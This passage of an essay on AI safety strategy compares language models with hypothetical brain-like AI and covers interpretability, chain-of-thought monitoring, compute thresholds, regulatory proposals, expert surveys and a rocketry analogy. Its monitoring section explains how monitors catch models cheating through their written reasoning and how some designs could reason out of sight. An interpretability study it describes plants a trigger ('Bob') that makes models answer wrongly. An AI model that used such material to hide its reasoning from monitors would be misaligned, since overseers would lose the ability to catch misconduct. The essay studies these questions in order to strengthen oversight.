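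Interpretability, the attempt to read a network's internal workings, depends more on the design. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three techniques on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures. A recurrent model carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. One technique, steering, changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs:

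steering vector = mean activation (answers showing the behaviour) − mean activation (answers showing the opposite)

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. For several behaviours, including flattery and refusal, steering had little or no effect. Another technique, which decodes the model's provisional prediction of the next word from its middle layers, worked much as it does in transformers.

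The third technique is the most relevant to deception. The researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's activations, on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead. On hard questions that mentioned "Bob", the model gave wrong answers, but the better probes still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, ranking a true case above a false one more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

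Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, worked with diffusion language models, which start from blanked-out text and fill in the words over repeated passes. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation *x* as a small set of active features *h* that people can often interpret. In its standard form, such an autoencoder learns by reducing

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

where *x̂* is the activation rebuilt from the features and λ sets the penalty for using many of them. The method needed some redesign. The team had to choose whether to learn from the blanks or the visible words, and had to repeat the steering on every pass.

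After that, steering often worked better on diffusion models than on ordinary language models. The team scored steering by how strongly the target concept appeared in the text, adjusted for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, the diffusion model Dream scored 0.38 and the ordinary model Qwen scored −0.02. In one middle layer, Qwen scored slightly higher, 0.14 to Dream's 0.11.

These results are encouraging if a new architecture still learns from text, but they are much less informative about brain-like AI. All the models had learned from human writing, and Dream's developers had even started from Qwen's weights. The researchers also relied on text to interpret their findings. Paulo and colleagues needed questions with known answers, and Wang and colleagues had a language model describe the passages that activated each feature. If a system learned mainly from reward, researchers would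 first have to work out what its internal states represented.

Training on human feedback also relies on imitation, because it adjusts behaviour a model has already learned by imitating people. Paulo and colleagues successfully fine-tuned their recurrent models on chat data, so at least that part of making a chatbot works beyond transformers. But Byrnes argues that a brain-like system would have no imitated behaviour for feedback to adjust.

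### Reading what a model writes

When a language model reasons in writing before it acts, another program can read the reasoning and flag signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works and why it may stop working. Models caught cheating have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Models write out their reasoning partly from habit, which they could lose. On hard tasks, though, a transformer has to write out its reasoning because of how information moves through it.

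Within the processing of one token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. It can return to the early layers only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A transformer with *L* layers that writes *n* tokens can therefore carry out a chain of at most about

*n* × *L* steps

where each step uses the result of the one before. With 100 layers, a plan that takes 10,000 such steps needs at least 100 written tokens. People can usually understand them, because pretraining taught the model to use words as people do.

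Korbak and colleagues warn that some newer designs can reason at length in internal states without putting any of it into words. They advise developers to consider whether to go ahead with such a design, and to explain the decision publicly if they release the system. The "neuralese" in *AI 2027* is an example of this kind of design.

A new architecture would not necessarily let a model hide its reasoning. One commenter on Ruthenis's essay guessed that Mamba could hide reasoning of any length in its running summary, while another thought it had much the same limits as a transformer. The first commenter proposed testing this by planting an error in one written step of a simple calculation and checking whether the model still reaches the right answer. If it does, it must have done some of the work without writing it down.

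*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that, even among ordinary language models, recent ones can already do so much without written reasoning that the future of monitoring is in doubt. It also describes a training objective that made models easier to monitor, though nobody yet knows how well the gain survives further training or deliberate evasion. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a simple way to detect a decline in monitorability, in which a language model scores how legible the written reasoning is and how much of the necessary reasoning it includes.

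A formal safety argument based on monitoring an AI's written reasoning requires more than a good monitoring score. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), advanced AI would have to "keep looking like LLMs" with readable reasoning, or developers would have to train a second model to translate. Developers would also have to show that the system could not cause a catastrophe without writing anything down. A brain-like AI might talk to itself in words, as people do, but its design would not require this.

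### Thresholds based on computation

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Computation is a convenient trigger because a company can estimate it before training starts and because scaling laws relate it to performance, although each scaling law holds only for a particular way of building and training a model.

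Byrnes's estimate for a human-level brain-like system comes to about 2 × 10²² operations, or one five-hundredth of the 10²⁵ threshold. A good gaming graphics card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. It would take about 3,000 years to reach the threshold but only about six years to reach Byrnes's figure, or five weeks with 64 cards.

Lowering the threshold that far would not help much, because the rule would also cover a great many harmless models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The Act does let the European Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities, but the Commission would have to know about the model. Ryan Greenblatt thinks early versions may be a thousand times less efficient. If so, they would need about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold would work better.

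A California bill from December 2026, SB 27, uses the same number differently. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it covers developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers could use only a set share of their computation for frontier research, including experiments. The bill could therefore affect work on a new method inside a large company, even if the experiments were small, but would not apply to an independent group.

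### Whether limits on scaling would backfire

Byrnes fears that a pause on large training runs could backfire by speeding up the search for better algorithms. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he guesses that scaling and this search compete for the same effort. He thinks that, with better algorithms, GPT-4's level of computation would be plenty for transformative AI, so the search, not further scaling, determines when dangerous AI arrives. He would rather see researchers keep important ideas unpublished, as engineers at SpaceX do, although he doubts that this would delay dangerous AI by much.

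*Foom & Doom 1* describes another side effect. Campaigns against AI tend to focus on language models, so researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. It says these researchers already describe their work with words like "controllability" and "robustness", and mostly believe what they are saying.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting research, including experiments on algorithms, as well as training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they suggest that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, that auditors check the figures, and that companies move most of that power away from improving AI's abilities. They roughly estimate that capping such work at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI ability by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent a takeover,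 and want governments to use the time to agree on a more durable arrangement.

A simple model gives an idea of how much a shift of effort could undo. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computation to improve AI's abilities. Cutting that to 15% would slow progress to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52%, of its former rate. To compensate, the company would need about 3.3 times as much research labour. That is a lot to get by moving people from scaling to algorithms, though AI researchers could eventually supply it.

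But Greenblatt's formula describes research on today's models. Byrnes is worried about people who try ideas on toy models and then publish them, and computation matters far less for that work. With exponents of 0.95 for labour and 0.05 for computation, the same cut would slow progress by only 7%, and 8% more labour would make up for it. A research cap therefore answers Byrnes's objection for the large companies, but does little about the route he expects. Nobody has measured how much effort a pause would redirect.

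### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei's sense of urgency comes from progress in the current line of research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, along with measures to slow development. He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

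The evaluators may be the most adaptable part of Amodei's plan. They would have roughly the same access as an employee, so they could notice a promising new method while it was still an experiment. Risk assessments would come later, when a company began to train or internally use a "frontier model", and a brain-like system might not look like one until it was already dangerous. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk. That power could apply to any design, but officials would have to recognise the risk in time.

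How much his speed limit would slow a different kind of AI depends more on who invents it. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The wait would also delay the next paradigm if language models discover it, but would make little difference if people discover it using small experiments. Lifland would prefer to pause all AI research and development while governments negotiate an international agreement. A pause would at least avoid steering companies from scaling to work on algorithms.

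Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law, and wants states to stay free to pass stronger rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, though neither thinks liability is enough. Liability applies to any AI design, but it cannot compensate anyone after an extinction, and a small group could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

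The table gives a rough judgement of how the main measures would fare on three routes.

| Measure | Language model that reasons in writing | Language model with hidden reasoning | Brain-like AI trained on a few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of ability | Works | Works | Works if there is time |
| Interpretability | Partly works | Partly works | Unknown |
| Human feedback | Partly works | Partly works | Probably fails in its present form |
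| Reading written reasoning | Works, with gaps | Fails without a translator | Fails without a translator |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Works | Works | Fails |
| Evaluators inside large companies | Works | Works | Works only if such a company builds it |
| Waiting period | Causes some delay | Causes some delay | Causes delay only if language models help invent it |

### Dividing effort under uncertainty

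Paul Christiano's case for working on the likeliest design leaves out how many people already work on it. Suppose that 950 safety researchers study language models and 50 study brain-like AI, which is a split like the one Byrnes describes. Suppose also that dangerous AI has an 80% chance of being a language model and a 20% chance of being brain-like, and that a fraction *t* of the work on language models carries over. If each doubling of the work on a route is equally valuable, the total value is

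0.8 log *L* + 0.2 log(*B* + *tL*)

where *L* and *B* are the numbers of researchers on language models and brain-like AI. One more researcher on language models adds about 0.8/*L* + 0.2*t*/(*B* + *tL*), and one more on brain-like AI adds about 0.2/(*B* + *tL*). The table multiplies these values by 1,000.

| Share of language-model work that carries over | Value of one more researcher on language models | Value of one more researcher on brain-like AI |
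|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.38 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.83 |

If nothing carries over, the next researcher does almost five times as much good by working on brain-like AI, even though it is the less likely route. The two choices are equally good when about 16% carries over. The probabilities are invented, and the formula leaves out that one route may arrive sooner or have problems that are easier to work on. But it shows that two people who agree on the odds can reasonably choose different work because they disagree about *t*.

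Some safety projects would carry over better than others. A method for reading activations that works on transformers, recurrent models and diffusion models is more likely to help with an unfamiliar system than a better monitor for written reasoning is. Someone who expects language models to be the dangerous route, but isn't sure, can hedge by choosing problems in language-model safety that depend less on how language models work.

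## How researchers form beliefs about the route

How researchers should divide their effort between routes depends partly on how likely they think each one is. They estimate this by asking colleagues, extending trends, reasoning about what intelligence requires, watching where investors put their money, and checking whose predictions about AI have been accurate so far.

### What surveys have asked

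The most often quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which published it in March 2025 alongside a report by 24 researchers. Of its 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, changes the question in two ways, though the article reports it correctly. Replacing "current AI approaches" with "language models" matters little, because anyone who expects scaling to fail for all current approaches must expect it to fail for language models too. Leaving out "scaling up" matters much more. Someone who thinks that one or two big ideas are missing, which Demis Hassabis considers about 50% likely,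 could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI to be a language model with additions.

Respondents also chose which themes to answer. Just over 55% answered on reasoning, 36% on *AI Perception vs. Reality* and 31% on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). If the AGI theme drew a similar share, the 76% comes from about 150 to 260 people, who may have chosen that theme because they already had strong views. In the embodied AI group, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, and AAAI warns readers to keep the self-selection in mind.

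One of AAAI's questions, about reasoning, bears more closely on the route. Of those who answered it, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It is hard to say what "half" would mean for a language model that writes proofs and has a separate program check them, so the result may support Gary Marcus less than it appears to.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey that 170 experts answered in 2012 and 2013, before language models became dominant. Respondents were asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and they could choose as many as they liked.

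| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine many mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms discovered by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| **Neural networks** | **39.6%** |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Emulation of a whole brain | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
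| Other methods that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| The theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| No method, now or in the future | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

Neural networks came fourth, chosen by about 14 fewer people than cognitive science. Today's systems combine neural networks with fast hardware and large datasets, which came fifth and sixth. The respondents didn't dismiss these ingredients, but little in their answers suggested that the three together would overtake everything else within ten years. The third of respondents who chose unknown methods were also arguably partly right, since nobody had yet invented the transformer.

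Some answers are hard to reconcile. About 30 people said no method would ever contribute, but only seven said the chance of such a machine would never reach 50%. The survey also missed some of the strongest sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research for decades, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom tried to measure this problem by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but they got only three more answers, which was too few to do so.

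The wording of a survey question can affect the answers as much as the choice of respondents. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference seems to come from how the researchers interpreted the questions.

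None of these surveys asked whether the first AI able to cause a catastrophe would descend from language models. A better survey would have respondents divide 100% probability among a few routes, such as a scaled-up language model, a language model with major additions, and a system that never learned from human text. Respondents would also rate how dangerous they expect each to be.

### Three groups of experts

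Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups according to how each expects progress to happen.

| Group | What they expect | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | More computation, with help from AI in research, is enough | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Dario Amodei |
| Paradigm shift advocates | Deep learning is a sound foundation but needs important new ideas | AGI between the 2030s and the 2050s, or later | Yann LeCun, with Gary Marcus at the sceptical end |
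| Economic sceptics | The economy will change slowly even if AI improves quickly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

The economic sceptics disagree with the other two groups about a separate question, so a person could be both a scaling maximalist and an economic sceptic. Sarma and colleagues call the groups ideal types, and they want governments to test their plans against each of them instead of deciding which is right.

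Steven Byrnes doesn't fit anywhere in the table. Sarma and colleagues write that paradigm shift advocates all believe the path to AGI runs through deep learning, but Byrnes expects AGI to come from brain-like methods that are not deep networks. This omission affects their policy advice. They suggest that people who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits concentrate on narrow AI and avoid the downsides of preparing too much. That would be sensible if a new paradigm were certain not to arrive before the 2050s, but Byrnes guessed in 2025 that one would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, and he thinks people have far too little time to prepare.

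### Trends and money

Scaling laws are regular, and the length of tasks that agents can complete has grown steadily. These trends are good reason to expect language models to keep improving at whatever the trends measure, but they are much weaker evidence about abilities that nobody measures.

Extending trends also favours the current line of research, because researchers can plot the scores of language models from 2019 to 2026 but have no data on a learning algorithm that no one has invented. Genewein and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict true paradigm shifts, so their discussion of new algorithms mostly describes how the present paradigm might evolve. That is a reasonable way to write about existing research, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the present paradigm will not be replaced.

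Investment has a similar bias, because investors can do well from a product that falls far short of AGI. A company that expects to sell billions of dollars' worth of programming help has good reason to build data centres even if it thinks language models will never run a laboratory. Spending is still more informative than a casual prediction, because companies are risking their own money, and the sums are unprecedented. According to Sarma and colleagues, even the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom received only about $500 million over a decade. Four technology companies now spend more than $300 billion a year.

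Beliefs about the route can also be partly self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It became a target for chipmakers, who feared falling behind. If most people expect AGI to come from language models, money and talent will go to language models, making them more likely to reach AGI first. But enthusiasm can't make a method work if it lacks something essential, so these beliefs affect which route reaches AGI first more than whether language models are sufficient.

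### Theories of what is missing

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes divides people who expect language models to plateau into two groups. Some have a theory of what intelligence requires and think language models lack it. Others are unimpressed by present models and expect data or computation to run out before the models become good enough. New results should quickly change the minds of the second group but may not change those of the first, because their theory may be consistent with many impressive results.

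A good theory of language models could reveal a limit before anyone reached it, but theories about them have had a poor record. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, points out that physics explains why a hot-air balloon can't reach the Moon, but no such law explains what a language model can't do. Around 2021 he was fairly certain that predicting the next word would never give a model an internal picture of the world, or let it stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He soon turned out to be wrong. He still suspects that some fundamental obstacle exists, but says he has no idea what it is.

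Carlini suggests that anyone who believes in such a limit should write down in advance a specific thing that language models will never do, and agree to change their mind if one does it. One of his examples is learning a new programming language from its manual. Byrnes's guess about a private programming language is similar but less strict, because a coding agent could use the language fairly well but still worse than he does.

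Some people change their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he used to think language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He dropped this objection after they solved important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the answer, but the forecasters' results in competitions support his view.

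Theories have had successes too. One commenter on Byrnes's essay wrote that in 2015 he had predicted that neural networks much like those of the time could scale all the way, and that they lacked only a flexible way to route information according to the input. The transformer supplied this two years later. If he remembers correctly, this was an impressive prediction. But many people had theories in 2015, and those whose theories failed are less likely to mention them.

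### Who has predicted AI well

Track records give some indication of whose forecasts to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but someone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months would have done quite well.

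| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
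| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the first two questions, but his forecasts were still far too low. He partly blames how he read graphs. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it like one from 10% to 12%. Only his revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too optimistic, and he still thought the result would probably fall within his range.

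Forecasters did better in other comparisons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several tests were close to the results. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were badly wrong only about a test of hacking skill, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Their FrontierMath median for 2025 was higher than the 32% Todd later predicted for 2026, so who makes a forecast can matter more than how far ahead they look.

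*AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly fast, was moderately too fast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to about 75%. The AI researchers in Todd's table erred in the opposite direction, predicting the solution of a great mathematical problem almost 28 years too late.

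These records favour people who take language models seriously, but they mostly cover how quickly the models improve on tasks with clear scores. Byrnes could accept every result in the table, because he no longer predicts that language models will stop improving. Company leaders have also often seen the next model before they predict what it will do, which gives them an advantage on short-range questions but not on the question of which line of research catastrophic risk will come from.

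Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to questions about the route. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of debate. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI systems that make forecasts might eventually help. They now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how far that success extends to unusual ones. A question about an undiscovered method of building AI is very unusual, and its answer may not be known for decades.

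### Selection, secrecy and professed belief

Researchers tend to join organisations whose approach they believe in, so agreement inside those organisations is weak evidence for the approach. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers believe in language models, and that 30% of the believers but only 5% of the doubters take jobs at language-model companies. The companies will employ 150 believers and 25 doubters, so about 86% of their staff will believe in language models, even if none of them knows anything the other researchers don't.

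Müller and Bostrom found that views on the route differed between groups of researchers. Of the respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% thought whole brain emulation might be one of the main contributors to human-level AI, compared with none of those who replied from the hundred most-cited AI researchers.

Selection can also make a group more skeptical of language models. AAAI's respondents were mostly academics, who rarely have the computing power to build leading models, and some may have stayed in universities because they doubted that scaling was the best way forward. Both groups are worth listening to, because company researchers see unreleased models and failed experiments, and academics have less to gain from a company's success. Carlini published his essay a week before he joined Anthropic, yet he argued that both expert-level AI within five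 years and a long plateau were real possibilities.

Researchers keep some of the evidence secret. In 2023, Byrnes declined to explain most of his reasons for doubting language models. He saw no point in spreading them if they were wrong, and he worried that they might help someone build dangerous AI sooner if they were right. Two commenters who had views about what was missing also withheld details. Byrnes has since argued publicly that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning, but readers can't tell how much he still leaves out.

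His reason for keeping quiet applies whether his ideas are good or bad, so his silence isn't evidence that they are good. Outsiders can give some weight to his general judgement, but not to an argument they haven't seen. Companies also keep much of their evidence private, including records of how much of their research is now done by AI. The public debate therefore leaves out some of the best arguments on both sides.

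Byrnes also noticed that some people who worry about AI, when asked, give a probability of 50% or more that dangerous AI will be very different from today's models, yet everything else they say and do assumes it will be a language model. This was his impression, not a survey result. A charitable explanation is that the language-model scenario is more urgent and easier to work on, so it deserves attention even from people who think it may not happen. An uncharitable explanation is that these people do not really believe the odds they give.

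Their forecasts can help to separate the two explanations. Urgency can justify working on language models, but it can't justify leaving the other routes out of a prediction. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI is 80% likely by 2030 if language models are enough, and 10% likely otherwise. If she gives the two possibilities even odds, she should put AGI by 2030 at 45%. If she says 75%, she is reasoning as though language models had a 93% chance of being enough:

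(75 − 10) / (80 − 10) ≈ 0.93

Byrnes wrote that many people who do not claim that scale is all AI needs still make something like that mistaken assumption in their guesses about when transformative AI will arrive, how much computation it will use and how hard it will be to align.

### How far one surprise should move a belief

Suppose there are only two possibilities, that the first dangerous AI descends from language models or that it is a different kind of system. After a new result, Bayes' rule gives

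new odds = old odds × *P*(result | descendant) / *P*(result | different kind)

In this example, AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, a result Todd had given a 7% chance. Three hypothetical researchers agreed with his estimate, and each began by giving the two routes even odds. The result surprised them equally, but they had different reasons for thinking it unlikely.

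| Researcher | Chance of the result if descendant | Chance of the result if different kind | Belief in descendant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana thinks only a system on the way to AGI could do it | 13% | 1% | 93% |
| Ben thinks it is more likely on that route | 10% | 4% | 71% |
| Chloe thinks mathematics is a special case | 7% | 7% | 50% |

The numbers in each row average 7%, so how far belief should move depends on how much more strongly one theory predicted the result than the other, not on the size of the surprise. Chloe has learned that AI is better at mathematics than she thought, which should change her view of mathematics but not of the route.

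Ben's numbers seem the most reasonable. Ana overlooks how much a proof checker helps, and Chloe overlooks that critics had often expected language models not to find new methods, which the models clearly can do in at least one field. Someone who chooses the numbers after seeing the result can defend any of the three rows, so Carlini's advice to commit to a line in advance is useful.

A researcher who started out more doubtful than Ben should still be more doubtful after updating. With Ben's numbers, someone who had given language models a 20% chance would move to about 38%.

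The later results on matrix multiplication and the Riemann hypothesis should also move Ben much less than the first one did, because anyone who has learned that AI can solve one great mathematical problem should expect it to solve others. If he treated the three results as independent and applied his ratio of 2.5 to each, he would go from even odds to about 94%, which is too high.

Failures, such as the scores of 15% and 2% in Epoch AI's test of AI research, are also evidence. If Ben thought such poor results were 60% likely on the language-model route and 90% likely on the other, he would lower his belief in the language-model route from 71% to about 63%.

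## Rocketry and aviation as comparisons

People on several sides of this dispute compare AI to aircraft and rockets. Sceptics of language models say that nobody reaches the Moon by building a taller tower or a better airplane. Liron Shapira and Steven Byrnes liken language models to airplanes and a future brain-like AGI to a rocket, and Byrnes warns that early rocket parts look worthless to anyone who builds airplanes. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people planning a Moon flight without calculus, and argues that researchers need to understand basic principles before they know what the machine will look like. These arguments are independent, and the history of flight supports some parts of them much better than others.

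### Towers, balloons and jet fuel

In the 1960s, a critic compared progress in AI to climbing a tree on the way to the Moon. In Carlini's version, builders start with towers, then try hot-air balloons, which rise much higher but can't leave the atmosphere, and only then think of rockets. Simple learning methods and hand-written expert systems both disappointed people who had hoped for general intelligence, and deep networks might do the same. In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between two invented characters, the sceptic says that no amount of jet fuel will get an airplane to the Moon.

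An airplane can't reach space because its wings need air to push against and its engines need oxygen from the air. Carlini gave up the tower argument about AI because he could find no comparable physical limit on language models.

Rocketry shows what a real limit looks like. A rocket moves by throwing mass backwards. If a rocket of mass *m* throws out a little of that mass at speed *v*ₑ, conservation of momentum requires *m* d*v* = −*v*ₑ d*m*. Adding this up over the whole burn gives the equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published in 1903:

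Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the speed the rocket gains, *m*₀ is its mass at launch and *m*₁ is its mass when the propellant is gone. A low orbit requires a speed of about 7.8 km/s, but a rocket also loses speed on the way up. Shortt (2017) explains that it loses more to gravity than to air resistance, so it tips towards the horizontal as soon as it can. The online notes *rocket equation* put the total Δ*v* needed at about 9.4 km/s. The ratio of launch mass to final mass is then e^(9.4/*v*ₑ).

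| Exhaust speed | Typical propellant | Launch mass for each tonne that reaches orbit | Share that is propellant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km/s | Gunpowder, at best | 12,000 tonnes | 99.99% |
| 2.5 km/s | Modern solid fuel | 43 tonnes | 97.7% |
| 3 km/s | Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 23 tonnes | 95.6% |
| 4.4 km/s | Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen | 8.5 tonnes | 88% |

The tonne that reaches orbit has to include the tanks and the engine. A drinks can holds about 25 times its own weight, so a ratio of 8.5 is possible, 23 is very hard and 12,000 is absurd. A rocket ten times heavier in every part has the same ratio, so it can carry more but goes no faster. A propellant with a faster exhaust lowers the ratio needed, because the exhaust speed is in the exponent.

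It is only half true that powder rockets were a dead end and liquid fuel was the answer. Fourmilab's *Rocket Science* applies the rocket equation to a modern solid-fuel booster that weighs 33.6 tonnes full and 3.9 tonnes empty. Its exhaust leaves at 2.4 km/s, so even with no payload it could reach only about 5.1 km/s, well short of orbital speed.

Engineers get round this by staging: stacking several rockets and dropping each one when it is empty. Suppose the casing makes up a tenth of each stage's weight. With exhaust at 2.5 km/s, a three-stage rocket weighing about 114 tonnes could put one tonne of cargo into orbit. With exhaust at 1 km/s, even an eight-stage rocket would have to weigh about 120,000 tonnes to do the same. So an engineer in 1850 who said that powder rockets would never reach orbit would have been right about the powder of the time but wrong about solid fuel. Someone who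 says today that language models will never become AGI could likewise be right about current models but wrong about later systems from the same line of research.

### Whether AI has a comparable equation

In both the rocket equation and the scaling law of 2020, a single number determines how much a developer gains from adding more of the same input. That number is the exhaust speed in the rocket equation and the exponent in the scaling law. A larger exponent would be the equivalent of a better propellant. If the exponent were 0.10 instead of 0.050, halving the loss would take only 2^(1/0.10) = 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more computation, instead of a million times more.

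Tsiolkovsky's equation predicts a rocket's speed, which engineers can compare with the speed needed for orbit. Scaling laws similarly predict a model's loss, but nobody knows what loss AGI would require, or whether any loss would be low enough.

Patel's sceptic tries to supply the missing target. He extends the scaling curves to the point where a model's text would pass for a human's over the length of a scientific paper, and estimates that training such a model would take about 10³⁵ operations, roughly five billion times as many as GPT-4. It would also need about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. The estimate of 10³⁵ operations is less certain than the 9.4 km/s needed to reach orbit. If it were as certain, it would nearly settle the matter.

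The estimate has not turned out to be that solid. No company has trained a model with close to 10³⁵ operations, yet models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They did so through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the estimate did not account for. The estimate may hold up better for open-ended research, where models are still much weaker. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040.

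AI does have a few strict but narrower limits, such as the fixed number of steps a transformer can carry out before it produces a token. Carlini lists this among the limits people thought language models could not get past. Models got around it by writing out their reasoning, much as staging got around the limit on solid-fuel rockets. Carlini's own example is the vacuum tube. Physics rules out a computer with a million tubes per square inch but allows one with a million transistors.

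To make the tower argument work, a sceptic would therefore have to show that the limit applies to language models however developers extend them. Byrnes's claim that imitation with fixed weights can't produce continual learning is one of the better attempts because it names a mechanism. But it is still an argument about what training is likely to find, and no one can use it to calculate how far short a given model will fall.

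### From fireworks to missiles

Chinese soldiers were using gunpowder rockets by the thirteenth century. The British fired William Congreve's improved version at Copenhagen in 1807 and Baltimore in 1814. These rockets flew a few kilometres at most, and armies largely gave them up later in the century as guns became more accurate.

Tsiolkovsky had already suggested liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen in 1903, but he never built a rocket. The American physicist Robert Goddard began with powder rockets and found that ordinary ones turned only about 2% of their fuel's energy into motion. With a nozzle designed for steam turbines, he raised that to more than 60%, and the exhaust speed to over 2 km/s. He also fired rockets in a vacuum chamber, which showed that they don't need anything to push against. When the Smithsonian Institution publicised his work in January 1920, a *New York Times* editorial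 claimed that they do and mocked him for not knowing it. The newspaper published a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

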